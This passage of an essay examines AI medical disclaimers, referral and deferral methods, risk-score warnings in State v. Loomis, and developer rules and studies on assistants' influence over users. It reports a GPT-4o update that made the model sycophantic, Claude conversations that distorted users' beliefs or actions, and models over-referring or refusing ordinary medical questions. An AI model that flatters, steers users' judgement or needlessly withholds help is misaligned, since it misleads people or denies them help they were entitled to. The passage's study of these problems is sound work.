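The downward trend for written questions is fairly clear, but its starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its mental health answers and only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions. The woman asking about ibuprofen would almost never have seen one even then. The 1% average for images in 2025 is harder to accept, because a simple average across the four models comes to about 10%. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for skin images, at 3.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest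 X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The researchers queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so their figures leave out any banner in the consumer apps.

Sharma and colleagues found that models that read the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which they consider a safety concern. The correlation may be mostly due to release dates, since newer models could be both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers. It is also not clear that giving fewer warnings with better answers is a fault.

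Measured disclaimer rates depend heavily on how a study defines a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and rated the 908 answers on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional. Of these answers, 97% pointed the patient to a professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers at all in the test by Sharma and colleagues, yet 89% of its answers in this study contained explicit or urgent advice to see a professional. A model can stop describing its own limits and still advise people to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to them.

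*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent measurement, found the same split in 35,055 answers about mental health cases from 41 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. An AI judge rated 85% of the answers as recommending a professional and 11% as stating that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. The study compared the judge's ratings with those of human coders, who often disagreed with one another about what counted as recommending a professional, so the 85% figure is less certain than the 11%.

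The 11% average isn't good evidence that disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because mental health was one of the topics on which Sharma and colleagues found the most disclaimers, and rates varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave the not-a-doctor statement in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91% and the newer Qwen 3.8 Max in 4% or less. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or generations. They also wrote each case in the voice of a clinician, a relative and a patient. Models gave the statement in 14% of answers to relatives and patients and 6% of answers to clinicians.

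Results for images conflict more sharply. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o included disclaimers in 96.9% of its responses. Sharma and colleagues found them in 11.7% of mammogram responses from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and in none from the November version. The type of image, the wording of the question and the model version may all have contributed to the difference. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave none with images, but each answered only five image questions.

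### Effects on trust and reliance

The decline matters only if disclaimers change what people do. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this in a randomised experiment with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Depending on the group, the advice came on its own, with a disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that didn't give the answer. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

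All three changes were meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means taking advice that is better than your own answer and rejecting advice that is worse. They made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. This may be because people can recheck the steps of an argument, whereas looking at a jar for longer doesn't help much. If so, a disclaimer that tells people to check advice will work only where they are able to check it.

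As with the house-price predictions, general caution does more harm the more often the software is right. If a program gives 90 right answers in every 100 and a disclaimer makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow each answer, they will reject nine more right answers and one more wrong answer per 100.

Of the three changes, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, and people liked the advice less with it. Bo and colleagues point out that the highlights show how uncertain the model was about each word, not how likely the claim is to be false. Research cited by Warren and colleagues suggests that plain verbal hedges may work better.

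Evidence from medical advice is weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Seven replies had disclaimers, which had no consistent relationship with whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Accuracy mattered far more. Inaccurate replies scored about two points lower for trust on a seven-point scale, though 27% of participants still judged the inaccurate advice on chest pain to be accurate. The researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and they classified the replies themselves without a clinician, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

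A disclaimer could even increase trust. Todkar quotes a participant who felt more confident because the notice made the AI seem aware of its limitations. That is one person's comment, but the effect is plausible, since people often trust a friend more for admitting what he doesn't know. Unlike a friend, who admits it when he is unsure, the software may show the same notice every time.

### Warnings to a judge in *State v. Loomis*

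Professionals such as judges also receive disclaimers. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored as high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

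The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge called Loomis "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and gave the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores, within limits. The scores may not determine whether a defendant goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether he can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must list these limits and carry a set of written cautions.

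| The caution | What a judge would need in order to adjust a score |
|---|---|
| The developer treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret | Which facts raised this defendant's score, and by how much |
| The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | How many people in his group reoffended |
| Some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | Error rates for each racial group, in both directions |
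| Nobody has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and it needs regular updating | Whether scores in Wisconsin run too high or too low |
| The developer built it for the corrections department, not for sentencing | Which sentencing questions it can inform, if any |

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but they don't indicate how much. If a black defendant scores 8 out of 10, a judge who takes the caution about race seriously could treat the score as a 7, treat it as a 5 or ignore it, and still be following the caution. The opinion also cites an analysis of Florida data, which the developer disputed, in which white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low risk. The written caution omits that error, so it doesn't prompt judges to question a white defendant's low score.

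The court had no figures to give because Wisconsin had not completed a validation study, and an invented discount would have been worse than none. The justices also wanted the notice updated as new data arrived. But a judge who receives five reasons for doubt, with no measure of how serious they are, may well make the same decision as without the notice.

It is hard to tell from this case whether the cautions would have changed anything, because the sentencing judge had not seen them and knew only the limits printed in the report. The justices accepted his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That statement is weak evidence, because he was defending his own decision and people can't easily tell how much a number has influenced them. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but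 may not "rely" on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but other people can't observe which of the two a judge has done.

The duty to give independent reasons is more promising than the cautions, because an appeal court can read the reasons and judge whether they would support the sentence on their own. Justice Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, also agreed with the result and emphasised this duty, writing that a court considering such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

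### A label and a control in DIASENTINEL

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that estimates each patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report for the physician. Every report must carry the disclaimer "for clinical reference only". The disclaimer means roughly that the hospital expects physicians to use their own judgement, which they already know.

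The system also checks its own report before the physician sees it. Four rule-based checks compare the risk score, laboratory values, trends and citations with the underlying data, and a language model checks whether the clinical guidelines support the recommendations. If a check finds a problem, a panel opens beside the patient's records, with buttons to accept or override the result. In one demonstration, the developers altered a report to say that a patient's fasting glucose was rising. The panel showed this claim next to the stable trend in the record. Unlike the label, the panel shows the physician a specific discrepancy and the evidence for resolving it.

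The checks also have gaps. The rule-based ones caught all 12 errors that the developers planted and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. The language model caught 16 of 20 unsupported recommendations. It had marked three of the four it missed as "uncertain", which the software counts as a pass. The panel stays closed when every check passes, so a physician could see a reassuring summary even when the model was uncertain. The checks confirm only that the report copied the risk score correctly, not that the score is right. All these tests used artificial cases, and Shueh and colleagues did not study whether physicians read the panel or just click "accept".

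The label could do more if it used figures the developers already have. A specific version for a high-risk patient might read:

> This patient is in the high-risk group. In tests on 4,982 patients, about 12 in 100 people in this group developed type 2 diabetes within a year, compared with about 2 in 100 in the low-risk group. The score does not account for age or ethnicity. Before ordering treatment, compare the HbA1c and fasting glucose in this report with the laboratory record. Dr Lin decides what to do next and records the reason.

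Dr Lin can learn from this notice how much the score means, which a judge could not learn from the cautions in *Loomis*. Most people in the "high-risk" group will not develop diabetes within the year, but a physician could easily assume otherwise from the name. The notice also identifies a factor the program ignores (the patient's age), gives her a check she can make in a minute, and creates a record that someone can ask her about later. But it is much longer than four words, and she may stop reading it too if it appears on every report. The figures would probably be most useful beside the score, with the request for a reason appearing only when she orders something.

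### Whom disclaimers protect

*Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) raises the suspicion that disclaimers mainly serve the provider. It found that whether a chatbot added a warning or refused to recommend a remedy depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the health complaint. The researchers accept that disclaimers may be necessary to protect AI companies from liability, but doubt that such inconsistent ones improve anyone's health.

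The experiments give this charge some support. A general warning costs the provider almost nothing and has small or inconsistent effects on users. It also lets the provider argue that a user who followed bad advice had fair notice, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Warnings can even help sell a product. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account of the ruling by the COMPAS vendor, equivant, quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions, under a headline stating that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

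A company that cared only about liability could still drop medical disclaimers from its chatbot's answers and keep a warning in its usage policies, where it doesn't interrupt conversations but users are less likely to notice it. The fall in medical disclaimers is therefore weak evidence against the charge that companies use them only to limit liability. How much legal protection a warning in the policies gives is uncertain. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice even though the correct rule was elsewhere on its website.

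Some disclaimers serve users. A person who believes she is talking to a pharmacist needs to know that she isn't, and some laws forbid software to pose as a licensed professional for that reason. Statements of scope and error rates help her too, but providers have more reason to leave them out because they reveal the product's weaknesses to customers. A hospital can insist on this information before it buys a diabetes program, but someone asking a free chatbot about ibuprofen has to accept whatever notice the company shows her.

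## Declining to answer and referring the question to a qualified person

A chatbot might tell a woman with high blood pressure that she can take ibuprofen and then add "ask your pharmacist". She already has an answer, so she will probably ask only if something in it worries her. Another program could withhold the answer, send her question to the pharmacist at her doctor's practice, and tell her when to expect a reply. She then has no advice from the program to act on before the pharmacist has looked at her case, although she can try a different chatbot. Withholding answers takes up the pharmacist's time and makes the woman wait, so the program needs a way to choose which questions to answer.

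### Coverage and selective risk

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces research on programs that may decline a case back to Chow, who worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the two usual measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those questions.

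Suppose a program receives 1,000 questions about medicines, estimates how likely it is to be right about each, and answers only above a set level of confidence. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Confidence required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 160 | 100% | 16% |
| 70% | 800 | 72 | 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 50% | 3% |

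Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% prevents 57 wrong answers, but it also withholds 243 correct ones.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, where the system accepts its own wrong prediction. This is the figure that matters to someone who has received an answer. Neither measure covers what happens to the people who didn't get an answer. A program with a selective risk of 3% could still do a lot of harm if the 500 people it didn't answer have nobody else to ask.

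### When a referral is worth its cost

A designer could set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and reduce errors from there. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also covers a cost-based model, which puts a price on both errors and refusals. In its simplest form, the program should answer only if

probability of error × cost of an error < cost of a referral

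If an error costs 50 and a referral costs 5, the program should answer only when its probability of error is below 10% (5 ÷ 50). At 4%, the expected cost of answering is 2, so the program answers. At 20%, the expected cost is 10, so it refers the question. For the 1,000 questions in the table, the 90% threshold gives a total cost of 3,250 (15 errors and 500 referrals). The 70% threshold costs 4,600, referring everything costs 5,000, and answering everything costs 8,000.

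The acceptable chance of error depends only on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral, and that ratio should vary with the question. If wrongly reassuring someone with chest pain is 1,000 times as bad as referring them, the program should answer only when its chance of error is below 0.1%. Few developers could show that their program is that reliable, so it should refer all such questions.

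The rule also depends on calibration, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence should be right about 95% of the time. If only 80% of them are right, the expected cost of each answer is 10 instead of 2.5, and the program will keep answering even though a referral would cost half as much. Developers who measure the overconfidence can correct for it, but a single correction won't work if the program is overconfident about children's doses and well calibrated for adults'. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that rejecting more cases can lower selective risk. That only requires the program to give its less reliable answers lower confidence. The cost rule also requires the percentages themselves to be right.

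### Learning to defer

So far, a referral has cost 5 regardless of who receives it. The expert can be wrong too, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with bringing the expert's decisions into the calculation. Their approach, which dates from 2018, is called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a method for training such a system using only samples of the expert's decisions. In its basic form, the system tries to minimise the average, over all cases, of

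r × [expert is wrong] + (1 − r) × [program is wrong]

where r is the probability of referring the case and each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

The system refers cases that the person handles better, which may not be the ones the system finds hardest. If the system answers 60% of questions on a rare drug correctly and the pharmacist answers 55% correctly, referring them makes the results slightly worse. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a consultation fee to the cost of the expert's errors. If the fee is 5, an error costs 50, and an expert is wrong 4% of the time, a referral has an expected cost of 5 + 0.04 × 50 = 7. The system should then answer when its own probability of error is below 7/50, or 14%.

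This approach treats the person as a second predictor, which suits some decisions better than others. An AI system used in court should refer sentencing to the judge, who alone has the authority to pass sentence, even when the formula would assign the decision to the machine. In some of the applications Mozannar and Sontag mention, the program makes the final decision on the cases it doesn't refer, so it is no longer an adviser in those cases.

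Most of these methods also assume that the expert performs equally well all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the usual 50. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases it has sent to the person and assumes that performance improves during a short warm-up and then declines. One of their simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. FALCON beat earlier methods when each system handled the same share of cases itself, but the fatigue was simulated. FALCON also handles a hard case itself when the expert is exhausted. This may be more accurate, but if the aim is to have an accountable person decide, it would be better to find a colleague or let the case wait.

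*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can receive in a period such as a working day, because a manageable monthly total can still include days with more cases than an expert can handle. If an expert can take 40 questions a day and the program sends 60, someone has to choose which 20 go elsewhere. A question referred on a Sunday night, when the expert is away, goes unanswered until she returns, so the program needs a second recipient for those hours, such as a nurse on a telephone line.

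### The steps of a referral

An advisory system needs some way to decide when to refer a question to a qualified person. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a service that originally used a language model to judge whole messages against a list of danger signs. Staff could analyse its mistakes only by reading its reasoning one message at a time. In the replacement, TRACE, the model only picks out symptoms from a fixed list and details such as the baby's age. Rules owned by the clinical team then determine whether the case is an emergency, and clinicians have added 48 rules without changing the model's instructions. Someone can therefore trace a referral to a rule and ask a clinician to justify it, but a symptom the model misses won't trigger a rule.

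Less obvious cases are harder to catch. *MATRI* (2026) reports on a maternal health assistant that sends prepared messages when it detects an emergency. On questions written from 150 patient profiles, it caught 95.6% of the cases that needed help immediately and 77.8% of those that needed it the same day.

The case then has to reach someone qualified to handle it. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the British symptom checker NHS 111 online recommended a call with a nurse for a patient with acute glaucoma, an eye emergency, instead of sending the patient straight to hospital. The nurse could have corrected that mistake. A chatbot that only recommends "a professional" leaves the patient to find one.

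Mrs Hale should receive the question in the woman's own words, the names and doses of her tablets, any kidney problems, and the reason for the referral. A summary written by the program isn't enough, because Mrs Hale would have nothing to check it against. The woman should know what the program is sending and agree to it. Meanwhile, the program should tell her to hold off on the ibuprofen. It should also tell her when she will get a reply and which symptoms mean she shouldn't wait for it.

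Finally, the people running the system need to learn the outcome of each referral. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of busy outpatient departments, recommends that a senior nurse confirm all high-urgency decisions, that the system flag patients who have waited too long, and that hospitals regularly compare its triage with patient outcomes. If Mrs Hale approves 95 of every 100 ibuprofen requests, the program may be referring too many. But her replies can't show whether it is referring too few, because she never sees the questions it answered itself. Someone also has to check a sample of those.

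### Tests of health assistants

The high referral rate that Reis and colleagues found doesn't show whether the models could identify who needed a professional. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* with a rule that sends everyone to the emergency department. Half of their 50 written cases were emergencies, so the rule would miss no emergencies but be wrong about the other 25 cases.

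The six models tested in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than that. They recognised 93–100% of the emergencies and sent at most 4% of the other cases to the emergency department. They were worse at recognising when someone could stay at home, succeeding in 51.5% to 87.9% of those cases. The cases were fairly complete and covered only ten kinds of problem, which probably made the task easier.

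*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming result. The study tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. The tool underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and overestimated it in 65% of responses to cases suitable for home care.

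Those 64 responses came from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the tool made no such error in 128 responses.

The test also required a single letter from A to D and did not let the model ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each of the four cases to six models, though not to ChatGPT Health. The models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original instructions, 50% when they replied in prose to messages written as a patient might write them, and 21% when they answered those same messages with a letter. All the errors in the prose replies were recommendations to see a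 doctor that day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Many were conditional, such as advice to go to hospital if a ketone reading was high or the patient couldn't take one.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Conditional advice is still risky, because it leaves part of the triage to someone who may be too ill to do it well.

Another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues is harder to attribute to the answer format. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the case also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. Other models also had trouble with crises. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the share of complete crisis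 responses ranged from 13% for Doubao to 40% for ChatGPT.

Sometimes a model should ask for more information before it recommends anything. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' accounts that became more detailed in stages. When models needed more information before making a recommendation, they asked for it 19% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where it shouldn't have done so yet, or at all. Gemini Pro did so in only 14.6% of those cases, but failed to recommend a professional in 63.7% of the cases that needed one. GPT-5.5 also helped build the cases and classify the responses, so small differences between models don't mean much.

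Real users also introduce errors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people consult chatbots about medical scenarios. Only 43% then chose the right next step, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). One user described "the worst headache I've ever had" and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. Another described the same condition without that phrase and was told to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI replied that the study used an older model, as most published tests do. But a newer model still can't take into account a symptom the user doesn't mention unless it asks.

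### When the professional is out of reach

In *Dental-TriageBench* (2026), human dentists referred patients slightly too often but missed far fewer necessary referrals than the models did. Erring toward referral is sensible when another appointment costs little. For an uninsured cleaner who would lose a day's pay, a referral might cost 20 instead of 5, which raises the limit in the cost rule from 10% to 40%. If she can't go at all, the alternative to the program's answer is her own guess.

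Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told KIOS that advice from these tools is "substantially better than nothing" for people who struggle to get care. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real". This is a good argument against refusing all medical questions, but it is much weaker in an emergency, because someone with ketoacidosis needs treatment that no chatbot can give.

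Applying the higher limit would also give riskier answers to poorer people, who may be least able to recover from a mistake. If an error costs the cleaner 200 instead of 50 because she can't afford the follow-up care, her limit returns to 10%. Unnecessary referrals hurt other patients too. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work had no significant effect on the urgency ChatGPT Health recommended, although their estimates were imprecise. A person's finances shouldn't change how urgently they are told to seek care, but they can affect whom the person is told to see. A program could send the cleaner to a free clinic or a nurse's phone line, much as a religious service might connect someone to a distant cleric by video. It can also withhold less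 by giving the woman with back pain general advice on keeping active straight away, so that she waits for Mrs Hale's answer only about the ibuprofen.

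## General-purpose assistants and decisions that belong to the user

A program can refer a question about ibuprofen to a pharmacist, but no professional is responsible for deciding whether someone else should resign. Suppose a payroll clerk tells ChatGPT or Claude that her new manager criticises her in front of colleagues and that she has slept badly for two months. She has £6,000 in savings, spends £1,500 a month and hasn't applied for any other jobs. She plans to resign this Friday and asks whether she should. A friend or a careers adviser might help her think, but the decision would still be hers. It is an open question how far the assistant should try to influence it.

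### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviors in the first edition, from May 2024. Taken literally, that would stop an assistant from arguing that Friday is too soon. Under the February 2025 edition, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them in pursuit of an agenda, which leaves room to disagree with the clerk for her own sake.

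OpenAI updated the document again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification matters for personal advice because people often build premises into their questions. If the clerk asks how to respond to a manager who is trying to force her out, the assistant has only her account of the manager's motive.

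Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh rather than rules, so that Claude can find a good answer in situations a rule-writer didn't foresee. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on Claude's behavior, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. The document applies to the general-access models, and Anthropic accepts that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

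| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an opinion | No flattery and no agenda; an objective point of view by default | Frank assessments, including unwelcome ones, but reticence by default on divisive political issues |
| Warning | Polite pushback when a request runs against the user's interests | Claude can voice concerns and should normally share relevant information unprompted |
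| A risky choice | Pushback should stop short of overriding the user's final decision | If the activity is legal and endangers only the user, Claude should generally favor autonomy |
| Avoiding dependence | A section added in October 2025 discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant | Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection |

Both documents would let an assistant tell the clerk that resigning on Friday looks like a mistake, but would have it respect her decision if she went ahead. They differ more on dependence. Anthropic's test makes sense for someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. It is harder to apply to a clerk who asks for help with every message to her manager, because a model has to guess what she would think of that habit in a year. Isolation is easier to spot in a conversation, but it is a narrower concern,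 since someone with plenty of friends can still leave her career decisions to a chatbot.

Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter and agree with users too readily. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged this sycophancy. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

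### Advice that needs a licence

Usage policies are separate from these documents and mainly restrict what customers do with a model. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that the model's behavior had not changed.

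A business that sold automated legal opinions with no lawyer involved could break the rule. The rule doesn't stop the model from explaining how notice periods work or what the clerk should ask an employment lawyer. The case is harder if she pastes in her contract and asks whether she would have to repay a training grant. The answer is tailored to her, but whether it requires a licence depends on where she lives. In England, most legal advice doesn't require one.

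Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, is more specific about the professional's role. When a business uses Claude to give consumers advice in fields such as law, health care or finance, a qualified professional must review the output before it reaches them, and the business must disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate involvement" could mean much less. Neither policy gives much guidance on resigning, because ordinary career advice needs no licence.

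The model can also receive its own guidance on these subjects. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions supplementary instructions on medical advice. But Anthropic rejects a blanket rule that Claude should always recommend professional help, arguing that it could teach Claude to care more about following rules than about helping people. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticises this reasoning for relying on Claude's self-image rather than on bad outputs. The criticism is fair, but a simpler objection to the rule is that the clerk would learn as little from a referral in every answer as from a disclaimer in every answer.

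### Handing the decision over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how often an assistant might displace a user's own judgement. The study, by Anthropic staff and outside researchers, covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

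The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. In the clerk's case, her beliefs could be distorted if Claude agreed that her manager and the personnel department were plotting against her. If she asked whether her manager was a bad person and accepted Claude's answer, the risk would be to her value judgements. If Claude wrote her resignation letter and told her when to send it, and she obeyed, the risk would be to her actions. Deferring is not disempowering in itself on this account, because a person can defer and still get what she cares about.

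Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. For actions, asking for input while keeping authority over the decision is mild. Regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. The clerk's single question would probably rate as mild.

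More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always chose "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% in health care and less than 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The average over all conversations therefore understates the rate for people discussing personal problems.

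The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners or relatives and later told it they regretted doing so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell a chatbot, or lower, since a few mistaken labels make up a large part of the total when only 18 conversations in 100,000 qualify.

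In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users' actions or judgement had been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. People who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. A company can use ratings to find harm that users have noticed, but it may miss harm they haven't, because a user who wrongly believes that her manager is plotting against her may be grateful to the assistant that agreed.

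This is a problem if developers train on such ratings, as OpenAI's sycophantic update suggests. Sharma, McCain and their co-authors also tested an Anthropic preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking its highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. The model was therefore safer than raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to correct the problem.

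### How many people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

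In the control group, which chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the advice. Some were presumably being polite or misremembering in the advice's favor, and trying a new running route is a much smaller decision than resigning. The difference of about 16 percentage points between the groups is a better measure of what discussing a personal issue added.

People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. They followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes more than 60% of the time, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems. They followed career advice less often than health advice (64.8% against 73.0%). Giving the model personal details about the user raised the overall rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suspect this effect could be larger with commercial assistants, which may remember dozens of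 earlier conversations.

None of this produced a lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but the same was true of hobby advice. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

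The lack of a benefit doesn't mean the advice was bad. Three weeks is too short to find out whether a change of career was wise, and a single conversation is a small intervention. The trial also provides little evidence about dangerous advice, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies (about 0.09% of all replies) before participants saw them.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. This is reassuring only if bad advice tends to be poorly justified, and language models are good at producing plausible reasons for bad advice.

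### When the reasons do the persuading

AI assistants' skill at persuasion is clearest in politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK how much they agreed with a policy position, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader and answered again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

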